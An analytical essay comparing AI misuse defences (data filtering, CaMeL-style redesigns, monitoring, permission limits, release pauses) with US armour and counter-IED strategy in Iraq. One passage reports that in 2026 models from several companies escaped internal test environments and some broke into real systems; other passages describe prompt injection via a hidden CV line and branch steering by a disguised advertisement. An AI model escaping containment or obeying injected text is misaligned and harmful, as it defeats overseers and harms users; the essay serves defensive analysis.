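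A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well on them. A model that can search the web could therefore recover some of what its training left out, although its user could run the same search. Circuit breaking, an older protection that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented models from using the supplied passages. Adding it to a filtered model gave the best results overall, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

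If a model stays on a company's servers, its ability to use information supplied to it could be an advantage. The company could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and give only trusted users access. This would help the professional biologists whose questions Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 still block.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, which worked no better than filtering alone. They discuss two other 2025 studies, led by Maini and by Li, in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. A school could not use filtering to stop its homework tutor from writing pupils' essays, because the tutor must know how to write an essay to teach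 pupils how to do it.

By August 2025, several leading developers had said that they filtered their training data for harmful content. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues ran their experiments on small models that were not competitive with the best models of that size, so the effect of filtering on a leading model remains uncertain.

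### How a redesign differs from an add-on

A defence is a redesign if it prevents certain kinds of harm even after an attacker has deceived the model. An add-on has failed at that point unless another filter catches the result. The distinction does not depend on whether the model itself changes. CaMeL is a redesign that leaves its language models unchanged, while training a model against known attacks changes the model but is still an add-on.

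| Defence | What it guarantees | Against whom | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or training against known attacks | Nothing, but it reduces the share of attacks that succeed | Outsiders and users | Some wrongful refusals |
| Sandbox | The agent cannot reach anything outside, provided the sandbox has no flaw | Outsiders, users and the model's own errors | Tasks that need something outside |
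| CaMeL without data rules | Outside text cannot add an action to the plan | Outsiders | 13 to 22 points on AssetOpsBench |
| CaMeL with data rules | Data also goes only where the rules allow, except for leaks the tracking misses | Outsiders | About half of the banking tasks it would otherwise complete |
| Filtered training data | Nothing proven, but the model lacks the knowledge and relearns it slowly | Users, including those who download the model | Expert help with the removed subject |

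Filtering the training data fits the definition least well. It removes the weakness instead of covering it, as a redesign should, but the only evidence that it works is that attacks have failed, which is also the only evidence for an add-on. It is also the only entry in the table that requires a company to train a new model from scratch.

### Whether restricted agents can do enough

The main objection to these designs is that they remove what makes agents attractive, the ability to look at a situation and decide what to do. CaMeL has to plan before it reads the untrusted text, so it cannot carry out a request such as "do what this email asks", where that text sets the task. The problem seems worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since where they should click depends on what the screen shows.

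Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, answer that computer screens are more predictable than they appear. They had the privileged model write a plan with many branches, for cases such as an already open browser or a cookie notice. As the plan runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers yes-or-no questions that determine which branch to follow. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was branches the agent never used.

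Foerster and colleagues report that the system retained up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance. The figure refers to 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected version completed 62 of them when it had five plans for each task and any one success counted. With a single plan it completed 31, or 28 per cent. The lower figure is closer to what a real user would get, because a user would need some way to pick the right plan out of five.

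The same caution applies to the finding that protection raised a smaller model's score from 24.4 to 29 per cent of tasks. The protected version had up to three plans per task. With only one, it would have scored about 22 per cent by the same count.

Fixed plans also left a weakness that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their tests, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent to another website. Clicking away such notices was already part of the plan, so the attacker did not have to add an action. CaMeL's data rules are hard to apply here because a click, unlike sending an email, has no fixed meaning. Comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to check did not reliably stop the attacks.

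The objection is weaker for an agent with a narrower job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email and calendar assistant would rarely need untrusted text to decide which actions it takes, so it would lose little usefulness with a flexible plan. The losses may also shrink as models improve. Foerster and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the model that wrote the plan, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models generally lost less. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, co-wrote both papers, but their figures include enough unfavourable results to be credible.

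Better models also weaken the case for using CaMeL, even with its drawbacks reduced. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the test on groups of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show immunity, because the test used a fixed set of attacks, and attackers who adapted had broken every leading model tried in a large study. For a company using GPT-5.5, CaMeL therefore helps only against attacks that this test did not include.

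## Position three: pursue the attackers, limit exposure or hold back release

Position three is to reduce the number of attacks that arrive, by catching the attackers or by keeping trucks and models out of their reach. Armour kits, MRAPs, filters and systems such as CaMeL are designed on the assumption that attacks will keep arriving. Most people who favour position three accept some armour or filtering, but they do not want it to take most of the money and attention.

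### Stopping the bomb before it goes off

In the summer of 2003 General John Abizaid, head of US Central Command, called IEDs his "No. 1 threat". That September the Army set up a small unit at his request to defeat them. Its motto was "Stop the bleeding", according to Lamb and colleagues, and it looked for ways to avoid bombs and disrupt the insurgents who made and placed them.

The Pentagon enlarged the unit in 2004 and again in 2005, and it eventually became the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), with hundreds of staff and more than $3 billion a year. There was a good argument for pursuing the attackers, since armour protects only the people inside one vehicle, while arresting someone who plants bombs protects everyone who would have driven or walked past those bombs. Some JIEDDO members scorned commanders who wanted to "place a cocoon around the soldier" instead.

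The Pentagon's division of work also steered JIEDDO away from armour. JIEDDO could fund the development of better armour for MRAPs, but only the Army, Marines and other services could buy vehicles.

The results were mixed. The Washington Spectator reported that the military spent $1.4 billion in 2006 alone on vehicle-mounted electronic jammers to stop bombs going off. The jammers also blocked the vehicles' own radios, and the military had to spend millions more fixing this. Commanders had been asking for MRAPs since 2003, so the magazine oversimplified when it concluded that the jammers' failure had led the Pentagon to push the vehicle. Lamb and colleagues credit JIEDDO and the armoured Humvee with making the average bomb less effective, although insurgents responded by planting more.

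Krepinevich and Wood (2007) pointed out in *Of IEDs and MRAPs* that insurgents could keep making bombs because the designs were simple and the materials almost inexhaustible. By their count, the Pentagon had already invested $12 billion in JIEDDO, its counter-IED organization.

### Keeping unarmoured vehicles on base

From 15 February 2005, commanders in Iraq no longer let unarmoured vehicles leave protected bases. The rule required no new armour and protected crews immediately, but it was practical only because the Army and Marines had already spent 18 months armouring vehicles. In May 2003, when there were few armoured Humvees in the region, the same rule would have stopped most patrols and supply convoys.

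When the rule kept a truck on base, armoured vehicles had to take over its trips. The rule also did not change the Humvee's flat floor. Two days after the rule took effect, Brigadier General Hejlik signed the Marines' request for MRAPs.

Commanders also limited exposure on a larger scale. Lamb and colleagues write that for roughly two years before 2007, General George Casey, then the commander in Iraq, pulled American troops back to reduce casualties and gave Iraqi forces more of the work. General Petraeus substantially changed that strategy in 2007.

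### Whether the MRAP could hurt the campaign

Krepinevich and Wood, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, gave their briefing in October 2007, when about 1,000 MRAPs were in Iraq. Gates had made the vehicle his top purchasing priority five months earlier. Both men agreed that MRAPs would reduce casualties and were useful for clearing roads and disposing of bombs, but they objected to replacing light trucks with MRAPs on a large scale, which they thought could make the war harder to win.

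Their argument began with the Army's field manual on counterinsurgency, which said success came from protecting the population rather than the troops. People who feel protected are more willing to say who is planting bombs. Soldiers have to meet those people to hear it, and a truck too tall and heavy to enter narrow streets keeps them apart. Armour could therefore save a patrol today but leave more bombs on the road later.

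Krepinevich and Wood found support for this among the generals and from Gates himself. A week before the briefing, Gates had said that the only way to defeat the bombs "over the long run" was to get tips from local people, or to persuade Iraqis to stop insurgents placing them. Lieutenant General Ray Odierno, who commanded day-to-day operations in Iraq, told his troops to "get out and walk". He said armoured vehicles cut them off from Iraqis and made them predictable, because the vehicles often had to move slowly along established routes. A March 2006 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, suggested that accepting more risk might end the fighting sooner and reduce casualties overall.

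Odierno was describing the up-armoured Humvee, so his complaint applies to the Army's first response to the bombs as well as its second. The argument is plausible, but it rested on the judgement of experienced officers and advisers. None of these statements included a measurement of how much information troops lost by riding in heavier vehicles.

The briefing also warned that higher fuel use would mean more supply convoys, many of them in lightly armoured trucks, which would give insurgents more targets. Krepinevich and Wood feared that fuel use could double, but that is probably too high, since the increase per mile was about a third. The briefing added that an MRAP might need a dedicated driver and an assistant in addition to the four soldiers who would have shared a Humvee.

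They expected insurgents to adapt to the MRAP too, and noted that EFPs had already proved effective against the Abrams tank. They compared the MRAP to medieval armour, which grew heavier as weapons improved until knights could hardly fight on foot.

The strongest reply to all this is in their own briefing, which quotes General James Conway, the head of the Marine Corps. He hoped that lower casualties would persuade Americans to give the campaign more time. If he was right, protecting the troops also helped the mission, because slowly winning people's trust requires years of public support at home.

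Wood and Krepinevich (2007) were more cautious than the opening of their paper suggests. They began by calling simple solutions to complex problems "almost always wrong" and applied that to the MRAP decision, but then said they did not aim to give a definitive answer.

### Gayl's reply

Franz Gayl, the Marines' science adviser, criticized the paper in his *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Case Study* for tracing the demand for MRAPs to some members of Congress and at least one senior commander. In fact, commanders at several levels, up to Central Command, had approved large requirements for the vehicles.

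Gayl also cited casualty figures for each type of vehicle to rebut the claim that MRAPs could increase casualties. Those figures do not rule out an increase, because Krepinevich and Wood were worried about casualties in other vehicles on extra convoys. Gayl's evidence on contact with Iraqis was favourable reports from regimental commanders and an interview with a colonel in Baghdad. He thought large vehicles might even reassure people that the Americans were committed to their security, but he offered no evidence from Iraqis.

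His better argument was that the Marines had wanted MRAPs mainly for long convoys, and would still have used Humvees in towns, where they needed to meet people. Gayl doubted that the military should replace its whole Humvee fleet with "cumbersome MRAPs". He and his opponents agreed on using both vehicles, but disagreed about whether the bombs justified the much larger programme of 2007.

Gayl also conceded much of position three. He called the MRAP a "last ditch" protection and thought the Marines might never have asked for it if they had been able to watch the roads properly. They had too few troops to cover western Iraq. From 2004 to early 2007 they asked for drones, cameras on towers and hidden sensors to fill the gaps, but officials at home delayed or refused the requests. The Marines eventually bought some equipment themselves, which from early 2007 let them find and kill insurgents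 who were preparing attacks. JIEDDO later paid for more.

Gayl's account shows that watching for attackers depended on the same slow approval process as buying trucks. He wrote that with the right equipment from the start, the threat from IEDs would have been "virtually non-existent", but that is an optimistic guess given how easily insurgents could make more bombs.

Some Marines still held this view after the MRAPs arrived. *Of MRAPs, IEDs and M1114s* (2009), a Military.com post, was written after an interview with Major General John Kelly, who had just finished commanding in western Iraq. The writer said he and Kelly agreed that protection came from "mobility, intelligence and eyeballs", not from "a bank vault on wheels".

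### Banning people who misuse a model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for attackers more easily than the Army could, because attackers have to send their requests to the company. It can close their accounts without changing the model or refusing other users' requests.

OpenAI has published a series of reports on such bans, including one on influence campaigns in October 2026. In June 2026 it described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that it had banned for covertly trying to influence debate about American technology policy. One group wrote comments and made images claiming that new data centres were raising families' electricity bills. In August the company banned a pro-Russian group that had promoted a think tank using research under the names of real academics. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*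 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group's members had used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get round OpenAI's restrictions.

The main objection is that banned users come back or switch to other AI tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that did both. OpenAI had exposed it in October 2024, and a year later reported banning more accounts linked to it. The operation was making material aimed at Africa and the UK, and had also tried to use other companies' AI tools to make YouTube videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the attackers it bans increasingly seem to use several models.

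A ban still delays an attacker and may reveal how the group works. But these reports describe only the groups that OpenAI caught, so they cannot show how many gave up or how many it missed. Insurgents in Iraq needed people willing to risk their lives planting bombs, while someone who loses a ChatGPT account risks much less by opening another.

Banning attackers' accounts has no effect once they have downloaded the model, and it works poorly against prompt injection. The applicant who hid an instruction in a CV had no account with the AI company, and banning the recruiter, who did have one, would punish the victim.

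But a company can watch for the attack itself. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, advised developers to keep detailed records of what a model reads, writes and tries to do. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, and a run of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it works. JIEDDO meant something similar by working "left of the boom".

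### Limiting what a deployed system may touch

David C did not expect monitoring to catch everything, and he was more doubtful about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He warned developers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

David C compared a language model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that people can trick into using powers they don't have themselves. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary program by making it check who is asking. He thinks that a language model will always be open to confusion, and that developers should therefore limit the harm it can do when confused.

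The simplest rule he recommends is that when a model reads something from another person, its permissions should drop to that person's. The rule came from a conversation between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. A job applicant, for example, may send in a CV but may not approve interviews or see other people's applications, so a model reading that CV should not be able to do either.

The rule does not protect the model's judgement. If the recruiter still asks for a score, a hidden line in the CV can raise it, so the recruiter has to check the result, which is part of the work the model was supposed to take over.

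The usual objection to such limits is that they make the assistant less useful, and it is a serious one. An assistant that loses its tools whenever it reads a stranger's email can summarise the email but cannot act on it. The redesigned agents described earlier are meant to recover some of that usefulness by controlling more precisely which actions outside text can affect. David C accepts that in the most dangerous cases developers may have to do without a language model.

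Commanders in Iraq could keep unarmoured trucks on base because they had armoured ones to drive instead. A company that restricts its agent usually has to give the work back to people, so it has a reason to relax the limits as the agent starts to seem more reliable, as Anthropic has done with Claude.

David C argued for setting limits early, citing the history of SQL injection, an older attack on website databases. It peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on these databases and few had protected themselves. A decade of break-ins led to safer standard tools, and the attack is now rare. He feared that companies would build language models into most of their software before taking the same care, and then suffer a similar wave of breaches.

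### Holding back a release

A company can also keep a model from attackers by not releasing it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, described several steps of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had, for example, paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, and separately delayed the training of its next model.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the release pause, which pushed back some launches. The company had found that its filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. The six weeks in Johnson's headline belong to the training delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces that passage of the essay. The steps were as follows:

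| What Anthropic held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were not good enough | Until the filters improve |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Not given |
| Pretraining of its next model, the main stage of training | Better alignment, and better protection against theft of the model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 |
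| Use of each new frontier model to develop later ones | A trial of a waiting period that Amodei wants in law | 14 days |

The release pause is the closest AI parallel to the February 2005 rule. In both cases the owner kept something away from attackers until it had better protection. The pause ends when Anthropic has improved an add-on defence, so it depends on position one. The training delay concerns a model that does not yet exist, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

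Holding back a release does not remove every danger, because a model can do harm before any customer has used it. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026 models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, escaped from internal test environments, and that some broke into real systems. This risk is a reason to limit use by a company's own staff as well.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's approach had led it to accept costly delays. Investors did not seem alarmed by the latest delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how significant the training delay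 was. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished training a group of models and would have paused then anyway. Another replied that the staff transfers were costly in themselves.

### When similar models are available elsewhere

The main objection to holding back a model is that attackers will soon get a similar one from someone else. Bruce Schneier, the security technologist who criticised Fable 5, made this case in July 2026 in ISMG's *Why an AI Harness May Matter More Than the Latest Model*. AI models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and he said neither restricted access nor government export bans would contain that ability. He thought models were "largely interchangeable", and that the ordinary software around them, which he called the harness, could matter more than the choice of model. Smaller systems that people can run on their own computers were also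 catching up.

Anthropic had used a similar argument when it defended Fable 5 by pointing to what other models could already do. If that is a good defence of a released model, it is also a reason to expect little from holding back the next one, unless the next one is much more capable than the models attackers can already get.

Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a pause cannot keep an ability out of attackers' hands for much longer than that. But a few months may be enough for Anthropic to retrain its filters, or even to build a new kind of defence, so Schneier's objection is much stronger against permanent restrictions than against a short pause to finish a specific repair. A pause also deprives defenders of models that can help fix flaws as well as find them.

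Amodei does not want Anthropic to slow down alone for long. He rejects a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He hopes instead that other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions, and he wants the law to require some of them. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that one proposal would block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. This would restrict American competitors, but not models published abroad.

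Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that a slowdown confined to the United States would be too short. His main concern is the risk of losing control of AI systems far more capable than people. He thinks it would take many years of slower development to make that risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, resuming slowly only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to continue.

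## Did more armour mean fewer deaths once insurgents responded?

Insurgents in Iraq turned to large buried bombs and explosively formed penetrators (EFPs) once up-armoured Humvees became common. According to Lamb and colleagues, American forces met about one EFP a week in the spring of 2005 and one every other day by the summer. Armour can therefore protect the people in a truck during an attack without reducing deaths overall, if insurgents respond with more attacks, bigger bombs or different targets.

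### More bombs, each doing less harm

Lamb and colleagues measure the effectiveness of IEDs by the share that caused coalition casualties. That share fell from over 50 per cent early in the war to under 10 per cent by autumn 2007, when MRAPs began to arrive in large numbers. But American deaths from IEDs rose between mid-2004 and mid-2007 because insurgents carried out many more attacks.

Suppose insurgents set off 100 bombs a month and 50 of them cause casualties. If better protection cuts that share from half to a tenth, insurgents need to set off 500 bombs a month, five times as many, to do the same harm.

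Whether protection saved lives in this example depends on why the attacks multiplied. If the insurgency was growing anyway, 250 of those 500 bombs would have caused casualties at the old rate, so the protection prevented casualties from 200 of them. If insurgents planted more bombs only because each one did less, the protection made them work harder but spared nobody. Lamb and colleagues think insurgents had to attack more often because their success rate fell, but they do not separate this effect from the growth of the insurgency. They also attribute the fall partly to measures other than armour.

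The success rate also counts a bomb that wounds one soldier the same as one that kills five. Larger bombs could therefore kill more people even while a smaller share of bombs hurt anyone.

Some Pentagon planners opposed more armour, arguing that insurgents would just build bigger bombs and that "you can't armor your way out of this problem." Lamb and colleagues reply that by this logic no army would ever use armour. They cite a division commander in Baghdad who said that MRAPs forced insurgents to make larger and more complex bombs. These bombs took longer to prepare, which gave American troops a better chance of catching the people involved.

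Larger bombs could still overcome the MRAP's protection. Time reported an attack that killed five soldiers inside one, blew off its doors and turret, and pushed the engine into the crew compartment. A single attack doesn't show how often insurgents managed this.

### Counting every death in a unit

Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan, the economists who questioned the MRAP's benefit, tried to measure the effect of armour after both sides had adapted. Their 2011 paper, *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, used restricted Pentagon data on 424 Army units over 71 months. They counted all deaths in each unit each month, whether or not the soldier had been in a vehicle.

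The Pentagon made Rohlfs and Sullivan disguise the vehicles as Types 1, 2 and 3 and the country as "Theater A". Their earlier slides, *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (2010), name Iraq and call the vehicles light, medium and heavy. Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* gives the study period as May 2004 to March 2010.

| Type | Typical vehicle | Purchase price | Cost of three years in Iraq |
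|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Unarmoured Humvee | $50,000 | $143,000 |
| Medium | Up-armoured Humvee | $170,000 | $345,000 |
| Heavy | MRAP | $600,000 | $780,000 |

The three-year cost includes shipping, fuel and maintenance. The Army replaced light vehicles with medium ones between late 2005 and early 2008, and medium vehicles with heavy ones from late 2007 through 2008. Rohlfs and Sullivan give no separate result for Humvees with bolt-on kits.

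They could not simply compare units that had MRAPs with units that did not, because the Army sent the first MRAPs to areas with especially heavy fighting. They could not rely on deaths before and after either, because violence was falling across Iraq as the vehicles arrived. Instead, they compared the change in deaths in units that received new vehicles with the change in similar units nearby. In simplified form, their equation for a unit's deaths in one month is:

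*deaths = a × medium vehicles + b × heavy vehicles + c × all three types + controls + random error*

The equation holds the total number of vehicles fixed, so adding a medium vehicle means removing a light one. This makes *a* the effect of replacing a light vehicle with a medium one, and *b − a* the effect of replacing a medium one with an MRAP.

The controls include the number of soldiers, their rank, age and experience, and the unit's other vehicles, such as tanks. A separate adjustment for each province in each month removes changes in the fighting that affected all units there. Another adjustment for each unit removes lasting differences between units, such as one always having a more dangerous job. The unit adjustment also helps with a gap in the data, which covered only about a third of a typical unit's trucks, because the share covered varied between units but seemed steady within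 each one.

### What each change of vehicle achieved

Rohlfs and Sullivan ran seven versions of the calculation with different controls. The results for infantry units from five of them are below. A negative number means that deaths rose.

| Controls | Deaths prevented per month by replacing 100 light vehicles with medium | Further deaths prevented by replacing 100 medium vehicles with MRAPs |
|---|---|---|
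| None | 0.075 | 0.048 |
| Province in each month | 0.067 | 0.000 |
| Each unit, and the general trend over time | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Each unit, and province in each month | 0.357 | −0.051 |
| The same, with a separate trend for each unit | 0.427 | −0.152 |
| *Needed to justify the cost* | *0.075* | *0.161* |

The last row depends on the value of a statistical life, the amount economists treat as worth spending to prevent one death. Rohlfs and Sullivan use $7.5 million. A medium vehicle costs $202,000 more than a light one over three years, so replacing 100 light vehicles with medium ones costs about $561,000 a month. Dividing that by $7.5 million gives 0.075 deaths.

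In the two versions with the fullest controls, which they trust more, the estimates are 0.357 and 0.427 deaths prevented a month per 100 vehicles. Over 36 months that is 13 to 15 lives, or about one for every seven vehicles. Seven medium vehicles cost about $1.4 million more than seven light ones, far below $7.5 million. Their own cost estimates, based on each unit's recorded spending, are $1.1 million and $1.8 million per life saved in these two versions. The highest across all seven versions is $24.6 million.

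An MRAP costs $435,000 more than a medium vehicle over three years. If a life is valued at $7.5 million, MRAPs must save one extra life for every 17 vehicles to justify the added cost. None of the seven estimates for infantry comes close to that rate, and Rohlfs and Sullivan concluded that MRAPs were not cost-effective for any type of unit.

The figure of one life for every seven medium vehicles is probably too favourable. An average infantry unit in the data had about 22 light vehicles and lost 0.048 soldiers a month. If replacing 100 vehicles prevented 0.357 deaths a month, replacing those 22 would have prevented 0.078, which is more than occurred. The estimates are also imprecise because, judging by the averages, the whole sample included only about 39 infantry deaths. Still, the up-armoured Humvee needed to prevent only about a third of an average unit's deaths to justify its cost, which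 is believable.

Results for other units were mixed. For artillery, engineers, military police and similar units, the two estimates with the fullest controls put the cost of the up-armoured Humvee at $2.4 million and $4.1 million per life saved. Administrative and support units, which saw little fighting, had no measurable drop in deaths. In armoured and cavalry units, deaths seemed to rise when better-protected trucks arrived. Rohlfs and Sullivan suggest that these units then used the trucks in place of tanks and other tracked vehicles, which were safer still.

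### MRAPs in a quieter war

Casualties in Iraq peaked in mid-2007 and had fallen sharply by the time the Army had many MRAPs. The average up-armoured Humvee in the data belonged to a unit that suffered casualties on 0.443 days a month. For the average MRAP, the figure was 0.101, less than a quarter as high. The MRAP therefore had few deaths left to prevent, however well it protected troops.

Rohlfs and Sullivan made a rough correction by multiplying the MRAP's effect by four. This put the cost of each extra life saved between $1.4 million and $4.1 million in their preferred estimates for infantry. They called this "very suggestive evidence" that MRAPs would have been highly cost-effective during heavier fighting. The correction depends on the assumptions that armour reduces deaths on days with casualties but not the number of such days, and that MRAPs would have worked equally well against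 the bombs of 2006.

Their averages suggest that the test was even harder for the MRAP to pass than this caveat implies. An average infantry unit in the sample had about 52 medium vehicles, and replacing all of them with MRAPs would have had to prevent 0.084 deaths a month to justify the cost. The average unit lost only 0.048 soldiers a month from all causes, so even a vehicle that prevented every death would have failed the test.

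The sampled units were also much safer than the rest of the Army in Iraq, with about a fifth of its battalions but only about one in 20 of its deaths (roughly 130 of 2,470). This may be partly because the people collecting the vehicle data had found busy units harder to work with. If the sampled infantry had died at four times their actual rate, or close to the Army's average, MRAPs would have needed to prevent a little under half of the deaths.

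The study is therefore good evidence against giving every unit MRAPs in a quiet period, but weak evidence about what MRAPs would have done for infantry in 2006.

Rohlfs and Sullivan made the conclusion sound broader in a July 2012 *Foreign Affairs* article, where they wrote that medium vehicles were just as effective as heavy ones for most units. They mentioned the calm period and allowed that a few units in intense combat might need MRAPs, but left out the estimate of $1.4 million to $4.1 million. Richard (2012), in *The MRAP Boondoggle (?)*, posted the full article on a forum for special forces soldiers. One soldier replied that anyone hit by an IED in an MRAP should be asked whether he would have survived in a Humvee.

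### Deaths per attack and total deaths

Franz Gayl, the Marines' science adviser, similarly objected that Rohlfs and Sullivan had not considered what killed each soldier, whether the death involved a vehicle, or how well each vehicle protected people in an attack (Gayl, 2013). He wanted researchers to go through casualty reports attack by attack.

Evidence on casualties per attack strongly favours the MRAP. Gayl, citing the Pentagon's Inspector General, told Breaking Defense that four to five soldiers died in armoured Humvees for every one who died in an MRAP in similar attacks. In April 2007 USA Today reporter Tom Vanden Brook wrote that no Marine had died in more than 300 bomb attacks on MRAPs in Anbar province. Columbia Journalism Review adds that those attacks caused less than one injury each on average, compared with two casualties per attack on other vehicles.

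The Anbar figures are not a fair comparison, because the Marines had only about 100 MRAPs there and used them mainly for bomb disposal. Bomb-disposal teams look for bombs, while supply convoys usually come upon them by surprise. Even so, these differences would not easily explain such a large gap, and the V-shaped hull gives a physical reason for it.

In *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) accepted that people were safer in an MRAP when a bomb went off. They argued that deaths per attack still exaggerate the benefit, because the measure leaves out any change in how soldiers and insurgents behave when the vehicle changes.

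Suppose 100 attacks on Humvees kill nine soldiers and 100 similar attacks on MRAPs kill two, so the MRAPs save seven lives. If insurgents then turn to foot patrols and kill seven more soldiers, deaths per attack on a vehicle have still fallen by more than three-quarters, but the unit has lost as many people as before. The economists used total deaths because they include the effect of that response.

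They suggested that insurgents might attack soldiers outside vehicles instead and that soldiers might take more risks in a safer truck. They also noted that drivers of heavy MRAPs avoided some dirt roads and bridges. They claimed strong evidence that armoured and cavalry units used tanks less after receiving MRAPs, but their 2011 figures clearly support this only for the earlier change to up-armoured Humvees. They had no data showing that insurgents switched from attacking MRAPs to attacking foot patrols.

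Gayl thought the insurgents' response had helped the Americans. He told Breaking Defense that MRAPs led to fewer attacks, used up insurgents' bombs faster and made their preparations easier to spot. This is an odd reason to count deaths per attack, because that measure leaves out attacks that were prevented. Total deaths would capture the benefit, but the study compared units within the same province. If MRAPs in one battalion also used up bombs meant for its neighbours, deaths would fall in both, and the comparison would understate the benefit. If insurgents attacked the neighbours instead, the comparison would overstate it.

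Gayl's other objections concerned the data and the controls:

- **Other changes at the same time.** More troops, new tactics and political deals with Iraqi groups also affected casualties. Rohlfs and Sullivan answered that their allowances for each province and month covered all of this. They cover only what was common to units in the same place and month. If commanders gave MRAPs to the battalions about to face the most danger, the study would understate their benefit.
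- **MRAPs missing from the records.** The Army's totals showed none in Iraq before late 2007, although Gayl pointed out that some had arrived years earlier. Rohlfs and Sullivan conceded this. The number he suggested, about 350, was small beside the Army's later peak of 8,500.
- **A narrow sample.** The data left out the Marines, who had asked for the vehicle first, and the whole war in Afghanistan. The economists agreed that their results applied only to Army units in Iraq in the period they studied.

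Rohlfs and Sullivan also said that their estimates were stable whichever controls they used. The MRAP did fail the cost test every time, but the estimated benefit of the up-armoured Humvee to infantry varied almost tenfold.

Christopher Lamb, who had led the earlier study of the MRAP, was only partly right to complain that the economists ignored the wounded. He cited Pentagon figures showing a much lower casualty rate for people in MRAPs (*Tell-Tale MRAPS*, Lamb 2017), but the 2011 paper does estimate injuries. For infantry, the change to up-armoured Humvees typically prevented about two injuries for each life saved. Counting those injuries cut the cost per life by about a quarter. That reduction was generous, because the economists described a typical injury as "serious" but used the higher federal value for a "severe" one. Their estimates of the injuries MRAPs prevented varied too widely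 to be useful.

Deaths per attack are the right figure for an engineer choosing between two hulls or a soldier choosing which truck to ride in. A defence secretary deciding how to spend $45 billion needs total deaths from a period with enough fighting to test the vehicle, and nobody has published those for the MRAP. Tests of AI defences have a similar gap when they measure success against a fixed set of attacks. Neither deaths per attack nor total deaths measure the effect on Iraqis' daily lives, which a writer in War on the Rocks thought MRAPs disrupted more than vehicles with less protection would have, though he also saw them save many lives.

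### From 40,000 lives saved to 2,000

In June 2011 the Pentagon office that ran the programme estimated that MRAPs had saved as many as 40,000 lives, 10,000 of them in Iraq and 30,000 in Afghanistan. According to *Gates* (Vanden Brook, 2011), the office based the estimate on the number of attacks and the number of troops in each vehicle, but kept the details secret. By then 5,979 American service members had died in the two wars. If the estimate was right, deaths would have been almost eight times as high without MRAPs.

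Analysts immediately doubted the figure of 40,000. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution said it seemed high, since Afghan forces were losing only about 2,000 people a year. John Pike, who ran the defence website GlobalSecurity.org, said that even half that many deaths would have ended American support for the wars.

Rohlfs and Sullivan suggested that the office had erred by counting everyone who was inside an MRAP during an attack as a life saved. That would be correct only if every attack on a Humvee killed everyone in it. Most attacks in Iraq neither killed nor injured anyone, before or after the MRAP arrived. Tadjdeh, in *The MRAP*, repeats this explanation and attributes it to them, but the Pentagon has not published its method, so it remains an inference.

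The Pentagon's own casualty rates show how large such an error could be. If 40,000 people had been attacked in up-armoured Humvees, 22 per cent, or 8,800, would have become casualties, compared with 6 per cent, or 2,400, in MRAPs. The MRAPs would then have prevented 6,400 casualties, mostly injuries. About 8 per cent of casualties in the economists' Army data were killed in action, which would mean about 500 lives saved. This is a rough estimate, because bombs under vehicles may kill a larger share.

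In 2012 the Pentagon released a much lower estimate, that the trucks had saved more than 2,000 American lives in Afghanistan. USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* reports that a senior official admitted the earlier number was overstated. The new estimate excludes Iraq, so it should be compared with the earlier 30,000 rather than the full 40,000, but it is still only about a fifteenth as large.

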